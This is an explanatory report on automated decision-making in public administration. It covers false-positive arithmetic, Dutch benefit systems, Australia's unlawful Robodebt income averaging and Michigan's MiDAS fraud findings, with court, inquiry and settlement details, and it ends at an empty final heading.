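# Automated refusals: how decision systems in government and business harm people, and who answers for them

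## What an automated refusal is, and how its errors are counted

"Computer says no" is a British catchphrase for a refusal that an employee reads off a screen and will not, or cannot, explain or change. The words appeared in 1970 as the title of a segment in an East German anthology film, "Der Computer sagt: nein", and in 1981 in the American police series *Hill Street Blues*. They became an idiom in 2004 through the BBC sketch show *Little Britain*, in which David Walliams played Carol Beer, a bank clerk and later a travel agent. The Independent on Saturday's *SAA's computers seem to be stuck on 'no'* (2009), a complaint about an airline's customer service, describes the routine, in which a customer wants to open an account or book a trip, and Beer taps a few keys, says the line deadpan and coughs in the customer's face. Sutherland (2026), in *The 'airport effect' that's ruining modern life*,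 compares the phrase to "jobsworth", the older British insult for an official who hides behind the rules.

The sketch doesn't show whether Beer could have done anything else. The answer matters in practice now that software is used to refuse people more important things than a holiday, such as benefits, home care, hospital stays and paid work.

### Decisions, recommendations and the power to change them

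An automated decision is an outcome for a person that software produces and that takes effect unless someone intervenes. A recommendation is a software output that a person must adopt before it takes effect. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of recruitment software that proposes candidates. Its proposals are recommendations if people evaluate them and decisions if the employer applies them automatically, so the same program can produce either, depending on the procedure around it. The Commission reserves the word "decision" for a process with no human intervention at all. That is slightly too narrow for this report, because a claimant also loses a benefit when software stops it and an official who could restart it never looks at the case.

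An override is a person's power to replace the software's result with another. Many procedures formally grant this power, but using it takes time to read the file, information to check the result against, and the authority to disagree. Approval by a person who lacks any of these is a nominal review. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes such reviews at the Dutch student grants office in the early 1980s, where officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications but in practice pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. Whether a person actually took part also matters legally in Europe, where Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

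### Designed and emergent decisions

In designed decision-making, the outcome follows from rules that someone wrote and that others could have read beforehand. Suppose that, under the written rules for a housing supplement, software refuses any household with an income above €30,000 a year. A family with an income of €30,400 can work out why it was refused. It can then dispute the income figure or argue that the threshold is unjust or unlawful.

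Decision-making is called emergent when it produces outcomes that nobody specified, and the term covers two things. One is a rule that a program derives from data. Suppose an agency has 50,000 old claims, each marked by investigators as fraudulent or honest. A program adjusts the weight it gives to each feature of a claim (such as the number of address changes or the lateness of a form) until its scores separate the two groups as well as it can. It then scores new claims, and the agency suspends payment on those above a cut-off. This is machine learning. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, describes it as techniques that usually generate models automatically, through exposure to training data rather than through explicit human instructions. Nobody at the agency wrote down that two moves and a late form make a claimant suspicious. But people chose the old cases, the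 features and the cut-off, and the old cases record whom investigators caught, which is not quite the same as who committed fraud.

In its other sense, "emergent" describes an outcome that no participant chose and that arises from software, targets, staff and law acting together. This doesn't require a system that learns. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how the Dutch state establishes a citizen's income. Employers' payroll packages calculate wage tax, and the figures pass through a social security agency to the tax authority, whose assessment fixes the citizen's official income. That figure goes into a national database, which other agencies use to decide means-tested payments. Suppose one payroll package books a bonus in the wrong year. Each body downstream applies its rules correctly to the figure it received, and a family loses a supplement without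 anyone intending it.

Errors are hard to correct. Zouridis and colleagues found that recipients mostly copy such data into their own records without checking its substance. In the systems they studied, staff could not delete a decision that had been coded into a database, even after the agency withdrew it. They could only attach a note saying it was wrong.

The same research suggests that written rules are not always readable. The child benefit and tax programs had grown over many years as new parts were added to old ones, and even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the rest of the process. Such a system is designed in the sense that people wrote all of it, but a citizen could not have looked up the rule beforehand.

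### From the official's desk to the designer's

Bovens and Zouridis gave the standard account of how public agencies came to automate their decisions. They start with the "street-level bureaucrat", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has considerable discretion in applying the rules. The Dutch student grants office once consisted of such employees. They judged whether applicants were gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They also gave girls less than boys because they reasoned that girls could sew their own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

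The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Automating one step forced the office to standardise the steps before it, because a template for the decision letter needs fixed categories of decision, and those need fixed items of information. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. The Student Finance Act of 1986 made the change official. Staff now typed in forms, the software produced and printed the decision, and a person looked at the case only if the student lodged an objection. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy.

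From about 1996, the office was moving towards a system-level bureaucracy, in which staff no longer even type in the data. Applicants enter their own, and the rest comes from other agencies' files. The remaining staff build and link the systems, manage the process, answer questions or handle objections.

Traffic fines changed in the same way, but faster. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case. After 1990 a camera recorded the number plate and a central office sent out a fixed fine whatever the circumstances. A driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing used to have some hope of a reduction, but by 2002 the law no longer permitted one.

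On this account, the discretion that officials lost moved to the people who turn a statute into software, because they have to decide what a vague term means before any case arrives. The designers of the student finance system, for example, interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that the administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading goes into every case the program handles, rather than only the cases one official decides. Theories of responsibility differ on who should answer for such an error.

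Bovens and Zouridis also see benefits in automation. Software is not swayed by irrelevant details that an official might notice through the window, such as whether an applicant came by car. They cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems supported the whole decision. Most of the errors came from cases that the system supported only in part, because civil servants relied on it too heavily there. If that holds generally, the worst arrangement may be the halfway stage, in which an official still handles the case but much of the judgment is built into the software, as Bovens and Zouridis suggest in a footnote. Their main worry about full automation is rigidity, because a rule applied without regard to circumstances can be arbitrary too. They propose hardship clauses, a guarantee that a member of staff will look at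 an individual case on request, and public access to the decision trees.

Zouridis and colleagues report that by 2014 software was deciding 77% of Dutch child benefit applications and some 90% of 11 million income tax returns a year. The software also selected the cases that officials decided, either because it had marked them as possible fraud or because data were missing, as with some births abroad.

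The account is explicitly limited to large agencies that process routine cases under if-then rules, and does not cover teaching or nursing. Zouridis and colleagues also cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that front-line staff in such agencies keep some freedom of interpretation, though the computer system hides it. A clerk who understands the program can still influence the result by choosing how to enter the facts.

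### Whether it is "AI"

The software that makes these decisions is often not artificial intelligence, so a reader might object that grouping a benefits calculator with a trained model confuses two subjects. Zouridis and colleagues compare their Dutch cases to a Norwegian housing aid program that, the legal scholar Jon Bing wrote, nobody would want to call an example of AI. In *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, Zajko (2023) notes that people increasingly use "AI" for any automation of decisions, and that "automated decision-making" is the more inclusive term.

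The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that runs on machines, works with some independence from people, may keep adapting once in use, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs may be predictions, recommendations, decisions or new content, as long as they can affect the physical or digital surroundings. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces most such definitions in standards and regulations back to the OECD's, and concludes that successive revisions made the ambiguities worse.

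Whether software counts as an AI system depends mostly on whether it "infers". In the European Commission's reading, a fraud detector trained on labelled transactions is an AI system, and so is an expert system that reasons from knowledge that human specialists encoded. Software that executes rules defined solely by people is not, and neither is a database filter, a spreadsheet or a predictor that merely returns an average. The Commission also excludes some uses of linear and logistic regression, statistical methods that an agency might well use for a risk score. On this reading, the €30,000 threshold falls outside the definition and the learned fraud score would normally fall inside.

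The definition of an AI system has poorly drawn boundaries. An expert system consists largely of rules that people wrote, and it is hard to say why it counts when other human-written rules do not. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary on the February draft, found no obvious logic in the examples and criticised them as contradictory on this point. The July 2025 version still includes expert systems and excludes purely human-defined rules. It is also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

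None of this changes much for the person refused. The family loses the same supplement whether the agency applied a written threshold or a learned score. The family's chances of getting a reason, or of reaching someone who can override the decision, depend on the agency's procedure. The label can determine which legal duties apply, but the Commission says the vast majority of AI systems will carry no regulatory requirements under the Act.

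How people can find a system's mistakes depends on whether its rule was written by people or learned from data. A lawyer can compare a written rule with the statute and see in one reading that it is wrong for everyone. With a learned rule, someone has to compare its results with the correct answers and count the errors.

### The arithmetic of false positives

Take 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. A model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and, by mistake, 5% of the honest ones. Those rates sound respectable. In numbers of people they come to this:

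| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

The 4,900 honest claimants whom the model flagged are false positives. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 1,600 out of 6,500, or about 25%, so about three in four flagged people did nothing wrong. Most flagged people are honest because the honest group is so large that 5% of its 98,000 members is much more than 80% of the 2,000 others.

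In general, let $p$ be the share of claims that are fraudulent, $s$ the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags, and $f$ the share of honest claims that it flags. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

Precision exceeds one half only when $s/f$ is greater than $(1-p)/p$. With 2% fraud, $(1-p)/p$ is 49, so a model would have to flag fraudulent claims at more than 49 times the rate at which it flags honest ones. The model in the example flags them at 16 times the rate.

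Even if the model caught every fraud, its precision would rise only to 29%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 62%. Precision depends as much on the share of claims that are fraudulent as on the model. The original model's precision is 64% when 10% of claims are fraudulent, but about 7% when only 0.5% are. A supplier's test result from one population is therefore a poor guide to precision in another.

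Overall accuracy is nearly useless here. The model classifies 94.7% of claims correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would classify 98% of them correctly.

Despite its low precision, the model can be a good tool for choosing which files to open. If officials picked 6,500 claims at random, they would expect to find 130 frauds; with the model, they find 1,600. That is a large gain, provided that opening a file does the claimant little harm. But if a flag stops the payment, 4,900 honest people lose money along with the 1,600 dishonest ones. Adding a reviewer helps only if the reviewer rejects about three flags in four, which someone doing a nominal review will not do.

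The example also assumes that the rates are known. In practice, an agency has to estimate them by investigating a random sample of claims, including claims the model passed, since otherwise the 400 missed frauds would go undetected. Appeals can't replace this sample, because a reversal rate covers only the cases that somebody appealed.

### How widely public bodies use such systems

Counts of government AI systems are scarce, and Canada has one of the more complete ones. It published its first federal AI register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses the full register. The register lists 409 systems at 42 of more than 200 federal organisations. Of these systems, 39% were in production and 44% were in development. About 86% serve internal purposes, and only 21.4% use personal information.

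Systems that government staff use internally can still affect the public. One system at the employment ministry highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers, and another identifies employment insurance cases in which a recalculation would change nothing. Officially, the first only informs an officer's decision. But Das and colleagues found that the register's entries rarely specify how staff learn to interpret the outputs or recognise failures, so a reader cannot tell whether staff can override a system in practice or review its outputs in name only. A register of AI systems might also leave out software that applies written rules, such as the conventional software that decided most Dutch child benefit applications in 2014.

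## Robodebt: an Australian rule that raised false welfare debts

In late 2014, Australian government lawyers warned that a proposed method of calculating welfare debts might conflict with the law. The government adopted the method anyway, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Between 2015 and 2019 it used the method to claim money from about 433,000 people, and it later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for doing so.

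A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023 under Commissioner Catherine Holmes. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview, which describes the procedure step by step.

### From a tax record to a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients declare their earnings to Centrelink, the payments agency, which reduces the benefit once earnings pass a threshold. The tax office has a less detailed figure, the total that each employer reports for all or part of the financial year. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared the two figures for years. Where they differed most, an officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the difference remained, asked the employer for exact payments. Officers checked about 20,000 files a year this way.

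Robodebt still compared tax figures with people's declarations but dropped most of the checking. The department planned to process 866,857 possible overpayments from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13. When the figures differed, the department wrote to the person asking for an explanation online. If the person did not answer, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software used income averaging, which spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights of the period under review. If the averaged amount for a fortnight was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the software inferred an overpayment, and the department claimed it back.

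The department could also add a 10% penalty, which implied that the person had broken the law by failing to report income. Holmes found no sign that anyone had considered the grounds for it. (A system in Michigan went further and issued findings of fraud without human involvement.) The department then took the money from current benefits or tax refunds, and it sent debt collectors after former recipients who did not respond. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, the collectors' work included debts as small as A$20.

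Under Robodebt, recipients had to stop the automated decision themselves by producing payslips up to five years old. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had gone out of business. Staff had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Letters to former recipients went to the address on file, which might be years out of date.

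In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the designers could expect that most people would not respond and that averaging would be the usual outcome once the system ran by itself. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts calculated by averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Answering the letter could be just as harmful, because if someone logged in and truthfully confirmed an annual total, the software would average it without warning them.

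### How averaging creates a debt

The figures in this example are illustrative. A person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefit. The benefit falls by 60 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. The person correctly declares zero income while on benefit and receives the full payment.

The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Divided by 26, that is A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. For each of those the software calculates a reduction of

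$$0.6 \times (1{,}000 - 150) = 510$$

dollars. Over 13 fortnights this comes to a false debt of A$6,630, or A$7,293 with the penalty.

More generally, let $y_t$ be actual income in fortnight $t$, $\bar{y}$ the average, $B$ the set of fortnights on benefit and $r(y) = 0.6\,\max(0,\, y - 150)$ the reduction for an income of $y$. If the person declared everything correctly, the false debt is

$$D = \sum_{t \in B} \big[\, r(\bar{y}) - r(y_t) \,\big]$$

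or nothing, if the sum is negative. Someone with steady earnings all year has $y_t = \bar{y}$ throughout, so the debt is zero and averaging does no damage. It fails for casual, seasonal and intermittent workers, who are the people most likely to move on and off benefits.

The error also arose because employers could lawfully report the whole financial year as the period of employment, even for a shorter job. If the employer in the example had stated that the job lasted 13 fortnights, the software could have averaged the pay over those fortnights alone and found no debt.

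Averaging can also miss a real debt. Suppose someone on benefit all year earns A$300 every second fortnight and declares none of it. On the same illustrative rates, that person has been overpaid by A$90 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$1,170 in all. But their income averages A$150 a fortnight, which is the threshold, so the software finds no debt.

### How many people it affected

Published counts of victims range from 433,000 to 648,000 because they cover different groups. The larger number is the membership of the class action that recipients brought in 2019. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021) summarises the first settlement of that case and gives enough figures to break the larger number down. The first row below was calculated by subtraction.

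| Group in the class action | People (approx.) |
|---|---|
| Averaged debt, nothing recovered | 52,000 |
| Averaged debt, some or all of it recovered | 381,000 |
| Recalculated debt, more recovered than the person owed | 13,000 |
| Debt based on other evidence, no excess recovered | 202,000 |
| Total | 648,000 |

The first two rows add up to the 433,000 people. The government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from them, about A$4,100 each on average, and collected about A$751 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims but does not define "victim". That count may include people whose debts were first averaged and later recalculated from payslips. The original plan's figure of 866,857 counts discrepancies, not people.

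Some of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts had in fact been overpaid, since irregular earnings are easy to misreport. Nobody has established how many, so the share of debts that were at least partly correct is unknown.

According to Eureka Street, the Commission heard evidence that the scheme was a factor in at least three suicides. Holmes was confident that there had been others. BBC's *Robodebt* describes the three deaths as a result of the scheme, which is a stronger claim. No reliable total exists. AAP reports that the Commission found that Alan Tudge, then the minister for human services, knew by July 2017 of at least two suicides in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor, but did not order a comprehensive review of it.

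### What officials knew, and when

Human Services made the payments, but a separate Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and law behind them. When Human Services first raised the idea in late 2014, in-house lawyers at Social Services pointed out that the statute required the use of actual fortnightly income. According to policy advice from the same time, an averaged debt might also be incorrect.

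In February 2015 officials put the proposal to two ministers, noting that Social Services believed it would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the document on 20 February. By 3 March officials had drafted a version for Cabinet that said no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Holmes did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the legal problem had gone away. She also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why the legal position had reversed within weeks. Eureka Street reports that Morrison has completely rejected the findings.

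The online system went into full operation in September 2016 and was soon sending out 20,000 letters a week. By December the press was reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, had written to the minister explaining why averaging produced them. In Holmes's view, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, and the government should have stopped or drastically revised it then.

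Instead, Social Services obtained a second in-house opinion, which allowed averaging "as a last resort" and cited no statute or case. It gave this opinion to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, and produced the 2014 advice only when he pressed for it. Officials explained the contradiction by saying that they had since given recipients a chance to correct the tax figures, but the proposal had included that chance from the start. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the rules in the system accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against later critics.

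Individual appeals changed just as little. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services complied in each case, did not appeal, and went on averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, which made them easier to ignore. According to *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a book chapter on automation in Australian social services, tribunal review corrected 0.05% of robodebt errors, and only people with the resources to pursue a complaint reached the tribunal.

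In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging. The department neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it. In March 2019, after a recipient named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court, government lawyers advised the Department of Human Services that her averaged debt had no basis in statute. Human Services recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

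In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, also advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence of steady earnings over the same period. The government then conceded a second case, *Amato*, and the Federal Court declared that averaged data was not enough for a decision-maker to conclude that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts from averaged data alone.

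### The government's case for the scheme

Ministers presented Robodebt as the recovery of taxpayers' money from people who were not entitled to it. The 2015 budget package that contained it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. The premise was partly reasonable, because some recipients had been overpaid and earlier checks had recovered real debts. Officials also argued that averaging was the best evidence available, and said they used it only when a person had been given the chance to supply better evidence and had not done so.

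That argument is factually weak because many people who did not reply had never received the letter or had not understood it. It is also legally weak because an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, even when the file contains little else.

The savings estimate had a statistical flaw too. It assumed that hundreds of thousands of unexamined discrepancies hid debts like those officers had already found. But officers had been picking the 20,000 or so most suspicious files each year, so the rest were bound to contain fewer and smaller overpayments, which lowers precision, as described earlier for rare fraud. Holmes also heard evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule. According to Money magazine, government agencies spent A$971 million on the scheme, more than it ever collected.

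Former ministers have said they stopped the program when they learned of its problems. The Australian Government, by then led by Labor, called this claim demonstrably false in its response to the Commission, because most of the people affected were targeted after early 2017.

### Refunds and settlements

In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised the government that it was bound to lose part of the class action, and the government announced refunds. The Commission puts the refunds at A$746 million and says another A$1.751 billion in debts was written off. In November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin, the government settled the remaining claims for A$112 million without admitting liability.

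Justice Murphy approved that settlement in June 2021. He called the scheme a massive failure of public administration but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. In September 2024 two of them applied to reopen the settlement and to claim misfeasance in public office. To prove this tort, a claimant must show that an official exceeded their powers, and that the official knew of, or was recklessly indifferent to, both the lack of power and the harm. A year later the government agreed to a new settlement, which the Attorney-General announced as A$475 million in compensation. Rowland's *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* called it potentially the largest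 class action settlement in Australian history.

Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*, approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. Including legal and administrative costs, the government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million. Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, which takes longer but can yield much more. Compensation for a recognised psychiatric illness is capped at A$50,000. For the first time, people close to someone who died can claim if they suffered such an illness themselves and can show that the debt materially contributed to the death.

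About 116,000 people registered, far fewer than the 433,000 with averaged debts, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* confirms that nobody else will be considered. Any compensation money left over returns to the government. No court has ruled on the misfeasance claim. Beach thought misfeasance would be hard to prove against individual officials, though easier from 2017 onwards. He had no doubt the state would have been liable for whatever its officials had done.

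### Software failure or policy failure

The online system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted the same job twice when an employer's name appeared in two forms. But even without these faults, it would have demanded A$6,630 from the person in the example, because officials had specified that calculation. In 2015 the department had also run a manual version, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied. Having staff in the process made no difference to people who did not reply, because the staff applied the same rule.

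*The Automated Welfare State* argues that automation itself was not the problem, and notes that Centrelink's earlier software had prevented some of the worst errors as the agency lost experienced staff. Holmes gave the technology more weight, calling the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

The two views are compatible. Officers had once reviewed 20,000 files a year, and the new system sent 20,000 letters a week. The same number of officers could not have investigated cases at that speed, and the promised savings depended on not hiring more. Robodebt is best described as an unlawful policy that software allowed the government to apply to hundreds of thousands of people. It was also a clear case of designed decision-making, because lawyers identified the flaw in the rule before it took effect.

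### The Commission's recommendations and the law in 2026

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes two recommendations that deal directly with automated decisions. First, the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. People affected should have a clear path to review, departments should explain in plain language on their websites how they automate decisions, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. Second, the government should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit these systems, including for fairness and usability.

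Publishing the rules would have let outside lawyers find the averaging in 2016, when the debt notices gave no explanation. But that might not have been enough, because the Ombudsman examined the rules in 2017 and approved them. Some of the less prominent recommendations address that failure more directly, such as a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman's investigations and a requirement to attach legal advice to Cabinet proposals.

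The government accepted all the recommendations, fully or in principle. But on these two it committed only to considering a framework and an auditing body, iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported. A public consultation on the framework closed in January 2025. In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of developing it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The Russian-language report *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (2026) noted that the government had still not decided which systems the rules would cover, how appeals would work or who would enforce them.

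Disclosure has barely improved since. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner searched the published material of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected, and would generally forbid them to automate discretionary judgements. While the bill was still before the lower house, the Centre for Public Integrity, a research organisation, warned in its report *Computer Says No* that the government risked repeating Robodebt. The Vietnamese outlet Tin Tức's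 *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* lists the centre's proposals, which include compulsory audits and an independent supervisor, much as Holmes had recommended in 2023.

Other bills concern single programs. One, which the Senate has passed but the lower house has not, would let assessors override an aged-care tool whose results they currently aren't allowed to change. By contrast, a government bill on disability support would allow computers to make "evaluative determinations", a term that covers exercising a discretion or forming a judgement. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, has warned that it would be harder for people to have these automated decisions reviewed.

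## Michigan's MiDAS: fraud findings issued without a human

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), software that could find a person guilty of fraud, set a penalty and start collecting it before any employee had read the file. The agency used it this way until August 2015. The state later reviewed the fraud findings the software had made on its own and reversed 85% of them.

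The agency had started developing MiDAS with private contractors in 2011, and it wanted the software to decide as many parts of a claim as possible. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* puts the cost at US$47 million. MiDAS followed "logic trees" (branching if-then rules), so it was another case of designed decision-making.

### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

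Judge Batchelder describes the procedure in her partial dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a 2023 decision by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. She drew on evidence from a lawsuit over MiDAS, and at that stage of the case the law required her to read disputed facts in the claimants' favour.

Some investigations began when a former employer objected to a claim, and the agency accepted these objections without question. Others began when MiDAS compared someone's benefits with the wages that employers reported each quarter. It spread those wages evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks, much as Robodebt spread annual pay over fortnights, so someone who drew benefits in January and started a job in March could appear to have hidden earnings.

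MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire. The form asked, "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?" and offered eight answers, which led to these results:

| Reply | Result |
|---|---|
| Needed the money; someone else filed the claim; someone else reported for the claimant | Fraud |
| Had not yet been paid; reported net instead of gross pay; did not understand how to report; thought the employer reported the earnings | Overpayment by mistake |
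| "Other" | The case left the automated process |
| No reply within ten days | Fraud |

None of the answers fitted a person who had been eligible. Someone who had declared everything correctly and ticked "I needed the money" received a fraud finding. The form also had a question about whether the person had intentionally given false information, but the software did not take the answer "No" into account. It also disregarded written explanations unless the person had chosen "Other".

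The US Department of Labor found that most of the automatic fraud findings were against people who had not replied. MiDAS searched records going back up to six years, so many of these people no longer claimed benefits. It sent the forms to the address on file, or emailed people a generic request to check an online account that they might not have opened for years. The ten days to reply ran from the mailing date. Thousands of letters came back as undeliverable and nobody followed them up, while many others never left the agency.

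The agency sent each fraud finding as three letters in separate envelopes, and none of the letters mentioned the others. Recipients had 30 days to appeal. The letters gave a telephone number, but state auditors later found that staff had left over 90% of the calls to it unanswered. People who appealed came to their hearings without the evidence against them, because MiDAS was not accessible there and the agency had no paper copies. The agency later began sending its reasons privately to the judges hearing these appeals. When some judges objected, the agency took them off the fraud cases.

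### Penalties and debts

The agency claimed back the benefits, added a penalty of four times that amount and charged interest at 1% a month. Batchelder treats the interest as compounding daily. On that reading, if $B$ is the benefit and $t$ the number of years that interest has run, the total debt is

$$T = 5B\left(1 + \frac{0.12}{365}\right)^{365t}$$

so US$400 in benefits grows to US$3,232 after four years. One actual letter demanded US$35,475, of which US$28,380 was penalty. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, said that no other state had a penalty as high and that most charged 10 to 15%.

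If people did not pay, the agency took their tax refunds and part of their wages. Debra Singleton, who ran the collection unit, testified that MiDAS sent monthly demands and automatically started seizing tax refunds. She had no power to stop collection, according to a 2021 ruling in the same lawsuit, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. When callers wanted to dispute the finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service.

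Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead claimant in that lawsuit, learned that she owed US$34,475 when she saw it on her credit report. Kristin Mendyk discovered a debt of US$32,758 when she applied for benefits again three years later. By then, the agency had taken her tax refunds and some of her wages. Both went bankrupt, as did a third claimant. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, reports more than a thousand bankruptcies among people falsely accused, as well as broken marriages and damaged credit scores that kept people from getting houses and jobs. It is hard to tell how many of the bankruptcies MiDAS caused, since the people affected had already lost their jobs. Cahoo, for example, was preparing to file for bankruptcy when she found the debt.

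Bankruptcy did not necessarily erase a fraud debt either. Agency staff usually sent the bankrupt person's file to the state attorney general, who could ask a court to keep the debt in force. The staff preparing these files had no procedure for checking whether the fraud finding was correct.

### What the state's review found

The best-known figure about MiDAS, an error rate of 93%, comes from a first review in 2016, which covered fully automated findings. The agency checked 22,427 findings and decided that 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Gilman applies the 93% to all of the more than 40,000 people accused, but the complete review gave a lower figure.

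The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The totals and the last column below were calculated from its percentages.

| Who made the finding | Findings | Reversed | Number reversed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
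| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

If the 40,195 automated findings include the whole 2016 batch, the agency reversed only about 74% of the rest. The 85% reversal rate is therefore the better figure for the automated findings as a whole. It implies that the precision of MiDAS, the share of its fraud findings that were correct, was about 15%. In the first batch, it was 7%. These rates cover only fraud findings, not all claims, so they don't show that MiDAS misjudged most of the people who applied for benefits.

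Some people whose fraud findings were reversed still owed money. In most of the reversed cases, the state concluded that people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency was also reviewing its own work. It reversed findings based on averaged wages unless an employer supplied weekly figures. Because employers were often slow to supply them, some reversals may reflect missing evidence rather than innocence.

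The review involved 49,910 people, including those with appealed cases, and the agency said it was refunding more than US$20.8 million. Appeals had settled only 4,955 of the fraud cases, about 7% of the total.

### Whether investigators made the difference

The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that human investigators prevented many false findings, but it doesn't show how many, because the two groups of cases differed. Claimants who answered "Other" left the automated process, while those who never replied got an automatic fraud finding. Investigators therefore probably saw more cases in which the claimant had explained what happened, and they may also have received cases with stronger evidence of fraud. To measure the investigators' effect, the agency would have needed to assign flagged claims at random to software or staff.

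Even the lower figure is poor, and staff made some of the same mistakes as the software. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency had reversed 47.5% of 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, and an investigator who accepted averaging as evidence could not catch the errors it caused. Reversals for all other reasons came to about 13% of the cases reviewed.

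Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press and described by Government Technology indicate that MiDAS also often lacked information it needed to judge a case, because of a fault in importing data.

### Warnings inside the agency

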